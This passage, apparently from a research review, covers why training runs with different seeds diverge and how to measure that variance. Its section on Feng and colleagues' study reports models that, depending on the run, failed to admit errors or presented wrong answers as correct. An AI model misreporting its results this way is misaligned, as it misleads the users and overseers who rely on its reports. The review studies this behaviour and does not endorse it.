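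The main benefit therefore depends on the product $\beta\delta$, just as the prediction of the two-layer model above depends on $ab$. The loss stays almost flat while $\beta$ and $\delta$ are small, then drops suddenly. The starting point determined which way the weights went in the two-layer model, but here Gibson and colleagues found that slight regularities in the data push both $\beta$ and $\delta$ up from zero. With an unlimited variety of training sequences, the network consistently forms the head.

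### Random timing

Even when every run would eventually acquire a skill, they can do so at very different times. Nguyen and Reddy derived the timing for their simpler task of copying a matching item's label. With $N$ items in the prompt and no possibility of memorising, the time needed is roughly

$$t \approx N\sqrt{2\pi}\; e^{-\beta_0}$$

where $\beta_0$ is the starting value of the model's preference for matching items. The time is in arbitrary units, so only ratios mean anything. A run that starts at $\beta_0 = -0.3$ takes 82% longer than one that starts at 0.3. Because the dependence is exponential, ordinary random starting weights produce the long tail of slow runs that Nguyen and Reddy observed.

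An incidental feature of the data can also determine whether runs succeed. In the standard version of the task, one label is usually slightly more common than the other within a prompt, and the more common label is slightly more likely to be right. This weak clue pushes the weights in the right direction. Nguyen and Reddy removed it by putting equal numbers of the two labels in every prompt. Across about 20 runs for each training set size, many more then failed to learn in context, and some settled on poor solutions.

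Random timing also occurs in language models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* examined Pythia models of five sizes, with ten seeds for each. One test prompt lists the numbers 1 to 9, then 1 to 8, so the correct next number is 9. Models of the same size first got this right at different points in training, and some of the smaller ones never did. All ten runs succeeded at both 160 and 410 million parameters, and larger models succeeded earlier on average.

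The probability of the right answer jumped between one saved checkpoint and the next. To test whether attention was responsible, the researchers imposed the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the jump on the checkpoint just before it. This alone recovered most of the improvement. The 16 heads included one that attended to the previous token and one that copied, the two parts of an induction head. The main tests used a single prompt per skill, which makes the moment of success easy to define but gives little evidence of how broad the skill is. The paper reports the same findings with several prompts.

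A synthetic task in the same paper suggests why such patterns are hard to find. The model receives 16 binary digits and must output 16 more, each of which depends on whether the sum of three particular inputs is odd or even. Attending to only two of the three doesn't help, because the third makes odd and even equally likely. Training therefore gives little guidance until the model attends to all three. The loss fell in sudden steps as the model learned individual output digits, and different seeds learned the digits in different orders. When the researchers biased the attention towards the right positions, the model learned the task almost immediately.

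### Competition between memorising and generalising

Late acquisition matters more when another solution can lower the loss in the meantime. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, that solution is to memorise the fixed stock of labels, using a part of the network largely separate from the part that copies. But the two parts share one training signal, so the copying part learns at a rate proportional to $c_1$, the average probability that the memorising part still gives to the wrong label. $c_1$ starts at about 0.5 and falls to 0.05 once the memorising part gives the right label a probability of 95%. Copying then develops ten times more slowly, and it never develops if memorisation finishes first.

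The outcome thus depends on whether the model learns to memorise or to copy first. The time needed to memorise $K$ items grew roughly as $K^{0.7}$, while the time needed to learn copying grows in proportion to prompt length. These rates imply that the stock size at which copying starts to come first should grow as prompt length to the power 1.43, and the measured exponent was 1.41. Near that size, the two take about the same time to learn, so small differences in starting weights determine which comes first, and runs split into two groups.

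Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, found four competing algorithms in transformers trained on Markov chains. A Markov chain moves between states at random, with a fixed table of probabilities for the next state given the current one. The researchers trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed list of 4 to 2,048 chains, each with ten states. A model can work out which listed chain produced a sequence and use that chain's memorised table, or it can estimate the table from the sequence itself. Either approach can use how often single states or pairs of consecutive states occur. Memorised tables with pair counts work best on the training chains, and estimation from pairs works best on new ones.

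A weighted mixture of the four algorithms reproduced the models' predictions almost perfectly, and the weights shifted with the number of chains and the amount of training. Memorised tables dominated when there were few chains, and estimation from the sequence dominated when there were many. With intermediate numbers of chains, models came to estimate from pairs and then slowly went back to memorised tables, which gave a lower training loss. As they did, performance on familiar chains kept improving while performance on new chains got worse. Stopping training at the lowest training loss would therefore have missed the version that generalised best.

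Park and colleagues varied the data and the length of training, but not the seed. Gibson and colleagues varied the seed in almost the same setting. They trained models with 64 different seeds using 94 chains, which is close to the threshold between memorising and generalising. Some runs formed an induction head early, others had not formed one after 50,000 steps, and few fell in between.

They also tested whether the outcome depended on which of the two solutions the network learned faster. Slowing only the learning of the induction head, without changing what the network could compute, roughly doubled the number of chains needed for the network to generalise rather than memorise. Telling the network which chain each sequence came from, which makes memorising easier, raised that number tenfold. Each intervention used only four seeds, but the effects were large and in the predicted direction.

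Capacity matters as well as speed. Gibson and colleagues estimate a second threshold at about 7,000 chains, above which the network lacks the capacity to memorise them. Between the two thresholds, a network generalises first and memorises later, so its behaviour depends on when training stops. Above the second threshold, they expect it to keep generalising indefinitely.

Changing the tasks during training can also affect which solution a model learns. In *Temporal Task Diversity*, Effiezal Aswadi, Britton and colleagues (2026) revisited the regression problem of Raventós and colleagues, in which a transformer learns either the training tasks or a general method close to ridge regression. They let each task drift slightly at every training step, or replaced tasks at random moments, rather than keeping the list fixed. The faster the tasks changed, the fewer the model needed at any one time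 to learn the general method. With 32 tasks, for example, a model trained on a fixed or slowly drifting list specialised in the current tasks, while faster drift produced something closer to ridge regression. This may be partly because a changing list exposes the model to more tasks in total.

The experiments varied the seed, with seven runs per setting, but the results were reported as averages. An average halfway between the two methods could mean that every run was halfway or that the runs had split, so the published averages don't show whether the seed determines the outcome near this threshold. Seven runs were also excluded as unstable outliers, which is reasonable for studying the average but removes some of the variation that a study of seeds should explain. The curves that track behaviour during training come from a single seed.

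### Behaviour that the reward does not cover

In these races, both solutions score well in training. Training may also leave some aspect of behaviour unconstrained, so that it can differ between runs. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of this, but it covers language models trained with reinforcement learning after pretraining, not in-context learners trained from scratch.

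Their main task, Countdown, gives a model four numbers and a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 8 and a target of 25, one solution is 5 × 3 + 8 + 2. The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on examples that included admissions of failure. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only success on the task. They measured the share of failed attempts in which the model admitted failure, excluding answers that never ended.

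Across 20 retrainings, the share of problems solved ranged from 0.340 to 0.490, while the share of failures that models admitted ranged from 0.257 to 0.903, with a standard deviation 3.9 times as large. The average admission rate fell only slightly, from 0.677 before reinforcement learning to 0.628 after, and half the runs ended above the starting rate and half below, so training did not consistently teach models to hide their failures. When models did not admit a failure, they either stopped without comment or presented a wrong answer as correct. These false claims made up 9% to 28% of failures, depending on the run.

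The result held for a second set of 20 Qwen runs, for 20 runs of OLMo-2-1B and for a shortest-path task. The evidence from larger models is less clear, because both admission and the ability to solve problems varied widely across 19 runs of a 7-billion-parameter model and eight runs of a 32-billion-parameter model. A different reinforcement learning algorithm produced a smaller spread, and smaller experiments with Gemma and Phi models did not show a spread as large as the original.

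### Rounding errors and late divergence

Feng and colleagues then traced the spread to differences as small as rounding errors. To save memory, a computer can process a batch of training examples in pieces and add up the results, and how it divides the batch affects only rounding errors. With the seed and data order fixed, six computing setups that differed only in this division produced admission rates from 0.186 to 0.848, while the share of problems solved stayed between 0.327 and 0.463. Repeating one setup exactly gave identical results all five times.

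Runs can also diverge late in training. The researchers saved the complete state of a run at step 150 of 300 and continued it ten times, changing only the random numbers used to sample the model's answers. The ten continuations ended with admission rates from 0.112 to 0.880, the widest spread in eight such tests. Across the eight tests, the median standard deviation was 0.10, compared with 0.19 across the 20 full retrainings, so much of the variation can arise in the second half of training.

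This differs from Kwok and colleagues' finding that sensitivity fades quickly, probably because in reinforcement learning a model trains on its own answers, which can make a chance difference keep growing.

### What makes a behaviour reproducible

Feng and colleagues repeated the test with a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question," in case admission of failure was unusual. When the initial examples contained the phrase but nothing in the prompt determined when to use it, its frequency after reinforcement learning ranged from 0 to 0.90 across runs. They then ended every prompt with one of two markers and trained the model to use the phrase after one and omit it after the other. All 20 runs followed this rule perfectly at step 150, and 19 still did at step 300. The phrase was the same in both conditions, so the explicit cue must account for the difference.

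Another control fits this pattern less neatly. The model learned to produce an arbitrary sentence about a copper kettle after failing, and this behaviour also remained relatively stable. Like an admission, the sentence depended on failure, and nothing else cued it. It is therefore hard to predict which behaviours are constrained enough to remain stable.

A more specific explanation for the differences between runs is that reinforcement learning penalises everything in a failed answer, including an honest admission at the end. This did happen, and shielding the admission from the penalty raised its frequency by 0.19 on average in a three-pair pilot. But larger tests, with up to 20 pairs, did not establish that shielding made runs more alike, and removing the penalty altogether left the spread between runs in place.

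Where runs diverged also depended on the answer format. In Countdown, nearly all models reached a point where an admission could begin, but they differed in whether they made one. Inserting the paragraph break that normally came before an admission made admissions more frequent and more consistent. Adding a message that the answer was wrong did not improve consistency further. A model may therefore have the information that it failed and still not report it, although these tests cannot establish whether it had detected the error by itself.

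### Anchoring and its cost

A developer could reward admissions directly, but would need to know in advance which behaviour to protect and be able to score it. This also fails once the model has stopped producing the behaviour, because there is nothing left to reward. Feng and colleagues tested a broader remedy they call anchoring. On answers that failed but followed the required format, they added a penalty for drifting from the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

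| Setting | Spread in admission rate, without and with anchoring | Effect on problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.189 to 0.089 | Lower |
| Shortest paths, 1.5 billion parameters | Falls to about 30% of its former value | About 8 points lower |
| Countdown, 7 billion parameters | 0.28 to 0.09 | About 7 points higher |

The spreads are standard deviations across runs. Part of the improvement in the first row comes from slower learning, because a model that has changed less has had less chance to drift. When Feng and colleagues compared anchored and unanchored runs at a stage where both solved equally many problems, the unanchored spread was 0.139, and anchoring still reduced it by 36%. The gain in problem-solving at 7 billion parameters comes from one model and one task, and the researchers do not take it as a sign that anchoring stops reducing problem-solving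 as models get larger.

Anchoring also has to start early enough. From ten saved states that runs had reached with anchoring, keeping it on cut the spread of later continuations by about half compared with switching it off. When anchoring was introduced only halfway through, the reduction was not statistically established. Anchoring only the end of the answer, where the admission occurs, had no detectable benefit, but anchoring the failed reasoning before it roughly halved the spread. To solve more problems, the model has to change that same reasoning, which may be why stability and task performance conflict.

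### Which causes apply to in-context learners

For in-context learners trained from scratch, the best-supported explanations for differences between seeds are random timing and competition between solutions. Nguyen and Reddy, and Gibson and colleagues, trained many seeds, predicted how the runs would divide, and changed the outcome by intervening. But their tasks were label matching and Markov chains, and competition between memorising and generalising does not obviously explain why Garg and colleagues' regression learners differed on unfamiliar prompts.

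In-context regression learners are probably sensitive to tiny changes, but this is inferred from image classifiers and language models. The inference is fairly safe, because the effect appeared as soon as a network had a hidden layer, and Nguyen and Reddy's formula implies a strong dependence on starting weights. It is unclear how much of the resulting difference would show in a regression learner's predictions.

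Weak constraint is the most plausible explanation for differences between regression learners, and the least tested. Training many seeds on Hill and colleagues' restricted inputs and comparing their predictions along the missing directions could test it. The training loss constrains those predictions as little as Feng and colleagues' reward constrained admissions. The runs might still differ less than Feng and colleagues' models did, because a regression learner receives fresh prompts regardless of its predictions, so a chance difference between two runs cannot affect their later training data.

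## How to measure variation between training runs

Few researchers measure the effects of randomness in any depth. A survey by Pecher and colleagues covers 415 papers that address randomness in learning from few examples. Of these, 254 only acknowledge the problem, typically by reporting one average over several runs.

Suppose an experimenter trains ten transformers on Hill and colleagues' restricted inputs, which vary along only 10 of 20 directions. Only the seed changes between runs, and the experimenter wants to know how much the transformers' predictions differ along the other 10 directions. This experiment has not yet been tried.

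### Setting up the runs

A sound procedure has five steps:

1. Fix everything except the seed: the code, the model design, the source of the data, the length of training, the software versions and the hardware.
2. Before training, choose the target method, the test prompts and the error above which a run counts as bad. Include familiar prompts and at least one kind of shifted prompt, and give every run the same ones.
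3. Train a few models with one seed repeated, to measure the variation that the seed does not control.
4. Train as many models as the budget allows with different seeds.
5. Score every run on both kinds of prompt and publish each run's scores, including those of runs that failed.

Repeating a seed matters because hardware rounding alone can make runs diverge. In *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers in four ways, with seeded randomness and hardware randomness each present or absent. For one standard classifier on CIFAR-10, accuracy across ten runs with a fixed seed on ordinary hardware had a standard deviation of 0.13 percentage points, compared with 0.17 when the seed varied too. The standard deviation was only 0.05 when the seed varied on controlled hardware, which shows how rough estimates from ten runs are.

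Eliminating hardware randomness increased training time by as much as 746%, depending on the model and the graphics card. Measuring the randomness may therefore take less computing time than removing it. *GSLM2* (2026), a paper on speech models, measures it, using eight training runs with the same seed alongside runs with different seeds.

The experimenter should also check that the seed reaches every random choice. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, reports that its three seeds changed the starting weights but not the data order, because the training software shuffled the data with a separate generator. Its standard deviations therefore leave out variation due to data order. Saving the starting weights and first few batches of each run, then comparing them across runs, would expose such a mistake.

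When an experimenter varies one source of randomness at a time, the result can depend on where the others are fixed. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, show this with the order of examples in a prompt. They asked Flan-T5, a small language model, to judge whether texts were positive or negative. With everything else fixed at one arbitrary setting, reordering the examples gave a standard deviation of 3.0 points, more than the 2.2 points they got when everything varied at once. When they repeated the test at 20 different settings of the other factors and averaged the standard deviations, the figure for order fell to 0.9. The same method works for training. An experimenter can measure the effect of starting weights, for example, by varying them under several data orders and averaging the standard deviations.

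### What to calculate

Suppose there are $R$ runs and $n$ test prompts, and $E_r$ is the average error of run $r$. The simplest measures are the standard deviation across runs, the range, and the error of the worst run:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{R-1}\sum_{r=1}^{R}(E_r - \bar{E})^2}, \qquad \text{range} = \max_r E_r - \min_r E_r, \qquad \text{worst} = \max_r E_r$$

Here $\bar{E}$ is the average of the $E_r$. The range tends to grow as runs are added, so ranges are comparable only between experiments with the same number of runs.

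These three measures use only each run's total score. The disagreement rate compares individual answers, averaged over all pairs of runs:

$$D = \frac{2}{R(R-1)}\sum_{r<r'}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[\,\hat{y}_{rj} \ne \hat{y}_{r'j}\,\big]$$

where $\hat{y}_{rj}$ is the answer of run $r$ to prompt $j$, and the square bracket equals 1 if the two answers differ and 0 otherwise. Zhuang and colleagues use the same measure under the name "churn". In regression, two runs almost never give exactly the same number, so the squared difference between their predictions should replace the bracket.

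Each run also has its own approximation gap. If $y_j$ is the correct output and $y^*_j$ is the target method's prediction, the gap for squared error is

$$G_r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[(\hat{y}_{rj} - y_j)^2 - (y^*_j - y_j)^2\Big]$$

One more calculation helps to decide between the sceptical view, on which every run learns an approximation, and the view that each run learns a different one. On any single prompt, the average squared distance between the runs and the target method splits exactly into two parts:

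$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r}(\hat{y}_r - y^*)^2 = (\bar{y} - y^*)^2 + \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r}(\hat{y}_r - \bar{y})^2$$

The first term on the right is the error that the runs share, and the second is the spread of the runs around their own average $\bar{y}$. Suppose least squares predicts 21 and three runs predict 12, 15 and 18. The average squared distance is 42, of which 36 is shared and 6 is spread, so the runs mostly differ from least squares in the same way. If they had predicted 15, 21 and 27, the shared error would be zero and the entire average squared distance of 24 would come from the seed.

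All these measures should be reported separately for each kind of prompt, because an average can hide variation that affects only a few cases. Zhuang and colleagues found that accuracy on individual image categories varied much more across runs than overall accuracy did. On a set of face photographs, results varied most for the groups with the fewest positive examples.

### Removing evaluation noise

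Part of any run's score is luck. If each run answers its own fresh set of 1,000 prompts and gets about 80% right, the choice of prompts alone gives the scores a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1000}} = 0.0126$$

or 1.26 percentage points. Variances from independent sources add up, so an experimenter who observes a spread of 3.0 points can subtract the noise:

$$s_{\text{true}} = \sqrt{3.0^2 - 1.26^2} \approx 2.7$$

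The correction is small here, but it would reduce an observed spread of 1.5 points to 0.8. With few runs, the subtraction can give a negative variance. Researchers usually count a negative estimate as zero, but it may only mean that the experiment was too small to detect a real spread.

Noise distorts the highest and lowest scores more than it distorts the standard deviation. If ten equally good runs were tested this way, their best and worst scores would differ by about 3.9 points on average, and the apparent worst would average 1.9 points below the mean. To avoid mistaking bad luck for a worse run, the experimenter can identify the worst run on one set of prompts and report its score on another.

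The problem is easier to solve on synthetic tasks, because generating prompts takes almost no compute. With 100,000 prompts per run, the noise falls to 0.13 points. Using the same prompts for every run also helps, because no run gets an easier test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* estimates that comparing models question by question can detect differences several times smaller than comparing their average scores can. On a benchmark with a fixed number of questions, each run still gets some questions right or wrong by chance, and Jordan's formula can remove this noise.

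If the model samples its outputs, the experimenter also has to test each run several times. In *Projected Distillation* (2026), language models trained with three different seeds scored 0.749, 0.311 and 0.688 on a set of mathematics problems. Resampling the answers of one trained model typically changed its score by only about 0.006. An error bar based on resampling alone would not have shown that another training run might score less than half as much.

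Evaluation noise can also account for most of the variance between runs, depending on the measure. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) trained agents to find a ball in a small grid world, using 30 seeds for each of two network designs, and tested every saved model three more times. It counted an agent as having "acquired" the task if it scored above a threshold twice in a row. Evaluation noise accounted for 76% of the variance between runs in this yes/no verdict. Detecting a 10-point difference between the designs would take about ten pairs of runs if the measure were the final success rate, but about a hundred if it were the verdict.

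### Crossing two sources of randomness

To separate the effect of starting weights from that of data order, an experimenter can give each its own seed and train one model for every combination of the two seeds. Statisticians call this a crossed design. The table shows invented accuracies, in per cent, for three sets of starting weights and three data orders.

| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Average |
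|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights A | 91 | 84 | 83 | 86 |
| Weights B | 81 | 80 | 79 | 80 |
| Weights C | 77 | 76 | 69 | 74 |
| Average | 83 | 80 | 77 | 80 |

The model behind the analysis is that each score is the sum of an overall average, an effect of the weights, an effect of the order and a residual:

$$y_{ab} = \mu + w_a + o_b + e_{ab}$$

Runs with weights A average 6 points above the overall average of 80, and runs with order 1 average 3 points above it, so the run with both, which scored 91, has a residual of $91 - 80 - 6 - 3 = 2$. The squares of all nine residuals sum to 24. Dividing by $(3-1)(3-1) = 4$ gives a residual variance of 6.

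The averages for the three sets of starting weights have a variance of 36. Each is an average over three runs, so $6/3 = 2$ of that variance comes from residuals, which leaves 34 for the weights. The averages for the three orders have a variance of 9, and subtracting the same 2 leaves 7 for the order. The starting weights therefore account for $34/(34 + 7 + 6) = 72\%$ of the total variance. With only three sets of weights, the true share could be very different.

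The residual includes hardware randomness and any interaction between the initial weights and the data order, as when a set of weights does well with one order and badly with another. To separate the two, the experimenter has to train more than one model for each combination.

The same idea extends to prompts and repeated tests. Reveron-Fonseca gives a formula for the variance of an average score, which for $R$ runs, $n$ shared prompts and $k$ tests per prompt becomes

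$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}\times\text{prompt}}}{Rn} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{Rnk}$$

The middle term covers cases where a run does better on particular prompts than other runs do. Using more prompts shrinks the last two terms but not the first. If true ability varies across runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, an average over three runs has a standard error of at least $3/\sqrt{3} \approx 1.7$ points, however many prompts are used.

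### When runs form two groups

Suppose all ten transformers trained on restricted inputs do equally well on familiar prompts, but on shifted prompts seven have an error of 0.02 and three have an error of 0.50. The mean error on shifted prompts is 0.164 and the standard deviation is 0.23. No run has an error close to the mean, and one standard deviation below it would be a negative error, which is impossible. The median, 0.02, is the same as if there were no bad runs. It is more informative to report that seven runs had an error near 0.02 and three near 0.50, or to plot all ten.

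Three bad runs in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate is 30%, an experimenter who trains only three models has a probability of $0.7^3 = 0.34$ of seeing no bad run.

Ruling out rare bad runs takes far more training. If a share $p$ of runs is bad, the probability that $R$ runs are all good is $(1-p)^R$. To be 95% confident that $p$ is below 5%, the experimenter needs this probability to be at most 0.05 when $p = 0.05$:

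$$0.95^R \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad R \ge 59$$

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of training runs turn out bad, you need 59 runs if none are bad, or 93 if one is. Ten good runs out of ten show only that the rate is below 26% at that confidence, and a limit of 1% would take 299 good runs with no bad ones.

Hartigan's dip test is a formal test for two groups. It measures how far the observed distribution is from the closest distribution with a single peak, and gives the probability, $p$, of a difference at least this large if there were only one peak. Zhao and colleagues got $p < 0.001$ with 80 partly reset language models. The test has much less power with ten runs.

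### A study with three seeds

Two 2026 studies show what small and medium-sized experiments can establish. Both concern fine-tuned language models, not in-context learners trained from scratch, but the same statistical methods apply.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model with about 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek. After several weeks of comparing training recipes, they retrained one configuration with three seeds. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a Greek test of mathematics, common sense and logic. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions.

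The standard deviation of the three scores is 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Even this wide interval assumes that scores are normally distributed, but two nearly equal scores and one much lower score give little support for that assumption. The low-scoring model did worse partly because it did not answer in the requested format on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two.

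Other behaviour hardly changed. All three models reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning was between 132 and 152 words long. Seed variance therefore depends on which behaviour is measured.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos also calculated how many runs a fair comparison of two recipes would need. To have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ at the 5% significance level, the number of seeds per recipe is

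$$R \ge 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across seeds. With $\sigma = 4.4$, their largest effect, 6.3 points, would need about 11 seeds per recipe, and an effect of 3.2 points about 40. They could not afford either.

These numbers are very uncertain because the formula squares an uncertain estimate of $\sigma$. Replacing 4.4 with each end of the interval gives a requirement of anywhere from 3 to about 400 seeds for the larger effect. Three runs were enough to show that single-run comparisons were unreliable, but too few to plan the experiment that should replace them.

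### A study with three data sets and eight seeds

In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter agent that operates a computer from screenshots to correct particular mistakes. They then measured how often it took the right action in recorded situations where it had gone wrong. For each of three tasks, they trained the agent with every combination of three independently collected training sets and eight seeds. The table gives the average success rate and the standard deviations due to training data and seed, on a scale from 0 to 1.

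| Task | Average | Data set | Seed | Residual | Test situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after placing an order | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Fill in the right form field | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.065 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Click a search filter | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

Retesting the same trained model added almost no variance. The seed accounted for at most about 10% of the variance on any task. On the hardest task, clicking the filter, the choice of data set accounted for 48%.

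Retraining can make a substantial difference even when the seed component is small. That component captures only a seed's tendency to do well or badly with all three data sets. If a seed does well with one data set and badly with another, that variation goes into the residual, along with hardware randomness. Changing only the seed while keeping the data fixed produces variation from both components. On the hardest task they combine to $\sqrt{0.12^2 + 0.22^2} = 0.25$, almost as much as the 0.26 from the data set. Sahu and Pandey also report that the same configuration scored 0.05 the first time they trained it and 0.86 the second.

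On the same task, scores from ten runs appeared to form two clusters, one around 0.09 and the other around 0.80. A fitted model put 40% of runs in the lower cluster, although only three of the ten scored below 0.10. The dip test gave weak evidence against a single peak ($p = 0.07$), and only on this one task. With five runs, it gave $p = 0.38$. A comparison of fitted models favoured two clusters more strongly, but ten runs are too few to determine whether there are two.

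The data may also partly explain the low cluster. When Sahu and Pandey subsampled their training sets from one batch instead of collecting each independently, the standard deviation fell from 0.36 to 0.18, and none of 24 runs scored below 0.10. An experimenter who reshuffles or subsamples a single data set could therefore miss a failure that would appear with new data.

In an earlier draft, Sahu and Pandey reported 0 successes in 14 on the filter task and wrongly concluded from this small sample that training could not teach the correction. Five seeds then gave success rates of 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76. They calculate that five runs or fewer are enough to show that training has some effect, but that about 46 per task would be needed to establish a difference of 0.18 between two tasks as variable as this one. If runs varied by a similar amount, comparing two single runs would get the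 direction of a real 7.7-point improvement wrong 33% to 44% of the time.

### Variation without retraining

Inconsistent answers from a finished model are easier to measure, but they do not indicate how much a retrained model would differ.

The examples in the prompt are one cause of variation. When Pecher and colleagues tested Flan-T5, the choice of examples contributed a standard deviation of 2.1 points, compared with 0.9 for their order. The choice of examples mattered across most of the models and datasets they tried, while order mattered mainly on tasks with many possible answers. Li and colleagues found a smaller difference, with the choice of examples having 9% more effect than order on classification tasks and 46% more on tasks with open-ended answers. The two studies used different models and tasks, so neither ratio is likely to hold in general.

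Irrelevant text can change answers too. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words before questions from four benchmarks. With reasoning switched off, the overall accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 changed by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark. But its accuracy fell by up to 12.2 points on the tenth of questions with the largest drops, and improvements on other questions offset this loss in the overall score. The largest such drop for any model was 53.2 points, for Mistral-Large-3.

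Selecting the worst tenth of questions exaggerates the damage, because it includes questions on which the model was merely unlucky. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this by simulating the whole experiment with answers given without the irrelevant text, then subtracting the apparent damage in the simulation from the damage they measured. The same correction would suit a study of seeds that looks for the prompts on which runs differ most.

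How much a question changed in one model was almost unrelated to how much it changed in another. On two of the benchmarks, the correlation between models averaged 0.00. A list of fragile prompts compiled with one model would therefore be little help in testing another, and whether it would help in testing another run of the same model is an open question.

Output sampling is the third cause. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, had language-model agents attempt 500 programming tasks ten times in each of several setups. Within each setup, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. One agent solved 34% of tasks on an average attempt, 16% in all of five attempts, and 53% in at least one of five. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, found that models are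 similarly inconsistent in refusing harmful requests. For four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, the decision changed at least once on 18% to 28% of requests across 20 combinations of sampling seed and temperature.

### Models too expensive to retrain

The full procedure is practical for small in-context learners. Garg and colleagues' transformer trains in about seven hours on one graphics card, so 59 runs would take about 17 days on that card, or less than a day on 59 cards. A frontier developer cannot realistically train 59 complete copies of a model to learn how often one goes wrong. Three experiments that need less compute can provide part of the answer.

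One method is to continue several runs from a single saved state late in training, as Feng and colleagues did with their models halfway through reinforcement learning. Averaged over many saved states, the variance between these branches can't exceed the variance between complete runs, because it leaves out differences that arose before the branch. A wide spread between branches is therefore good evidence that complete runs would differ, but a narrow spread is only weak evidence that they would be similar. *GSLM2* shows how much a late test can miss. Its speech models train in two stages, and the early stage contributed more variance than the later one on every reported measure.

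Another substitute for full training runs is to reset some layers of a finished model and retrain it, as Zhao and colleagues did. Researchers can use dozens of these partial runs to see whether runs can fall into separate groups by their performance on a skill, but not how often full runs would do so.

The last method is to train many small models from scratch on the same kind of data. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* uses ten runs per size, which is usually enough to reveal a common failure, but a failure that affects 5% of runs would be absent from all ten about 60% of the time. Experimenters also can't apply a small model's failure rate to a large one, because the share of successful runs changes with size.

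All three experiments can provide evidence that runs of a large model would differ, but none can set an upper limit on how often a complete run would be bad. The 59 clean runs provide that limit for a small model.

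## Whether inconsistency between runs rules out high-stakes use

The seed can change where a model makes its mistakes, and in some uses even one mistake is too many. That may be a reason to keep in-context learners out of such uses. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An in-context learner only approximates its target method, so it gets some inputs wrong that the method would get right.
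2. Which inputs it gets wrong depends partly on the training seed.
3. Ordinary tests do not reveal those inputs.
4. High-stakes use requires assurance that the model will not fail where failure would cause unacceptable harm.
5. So nobody should put an in-context learner to high-stakes use without further safeguards.

This argument is a reconstruction. Different authors defend its premises, and none of them combines all four to reach this conclusion. The closest source is *Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute. It presents premises 2 to 4 as problems for researchers to solve and does not argue against using the models.

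### What makes a setting high-stakes

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The paper calls a setting low-stakes if it would take many bad actions to cause an unacceptable outcome, and high-stakes if a few would be enough.

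Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being bad. If one bad action can cause unacceptable harm, the chance of harm is $1 - 0.999^{1000} = 63\%$. If unacceptable harm requires ten bad actions, the chance is about one in ten million. The error rate is the same in both cases, so it is not enough to determine whether the agent is safe to use.

Differences between runs can undo the reassuring result. Suppose nine training runs in ten produce an agent that never acts badly, and the tenth produces one that acts badly 1% of the time. The average error rate is still 0.1%. But the bad agent has a 54% chance of taking ten or more bad actions, so the chance of harm from a randomly chosen run is about 5%. Buhl and colleagues allow for this by using a probability distribution over the error rate instead of a single figure.

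### How well the premises hold

Hill and colleagues and Liu and colleagues defend the first premise for regression, where their transformers failed on prompts unlike those in training. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, make a more general case. They show that training a model to predict each item from the ones before it amounts to minimising

$$\sum_{i} -\log_2 p(d_{i+1} \mid d_1, \dots, d_i)$$

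where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to item $d_{i+1}$ before seeing it. The sum is the number of bits it takes to store the data with the model's help. A learner that predicts well after a few examples needs fewer bits than one that adapts slowly, so the objective favours simple rules that fit the data. That is a sensible thing to reward. Even so, they found that current in-context learners can underfit, which means missing patterns in the examples, and can fail on new tasks.

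On familiar data, the gap between a trained network's predictions and exact Bayesian prediction can be very small. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) trained several kinds of network, including transformers, on streams of zeros and ones in which the probability of a one changed abruptly at hidden moments. An exact Bayesian predictor has to weigh many possible sets of switching points, and the trained networks came close to matching it. A perfect match is possible only if the architecture has weights that produce it and training finds them. All runs share the architecture, but whether training finds those weights can depend on the seed.

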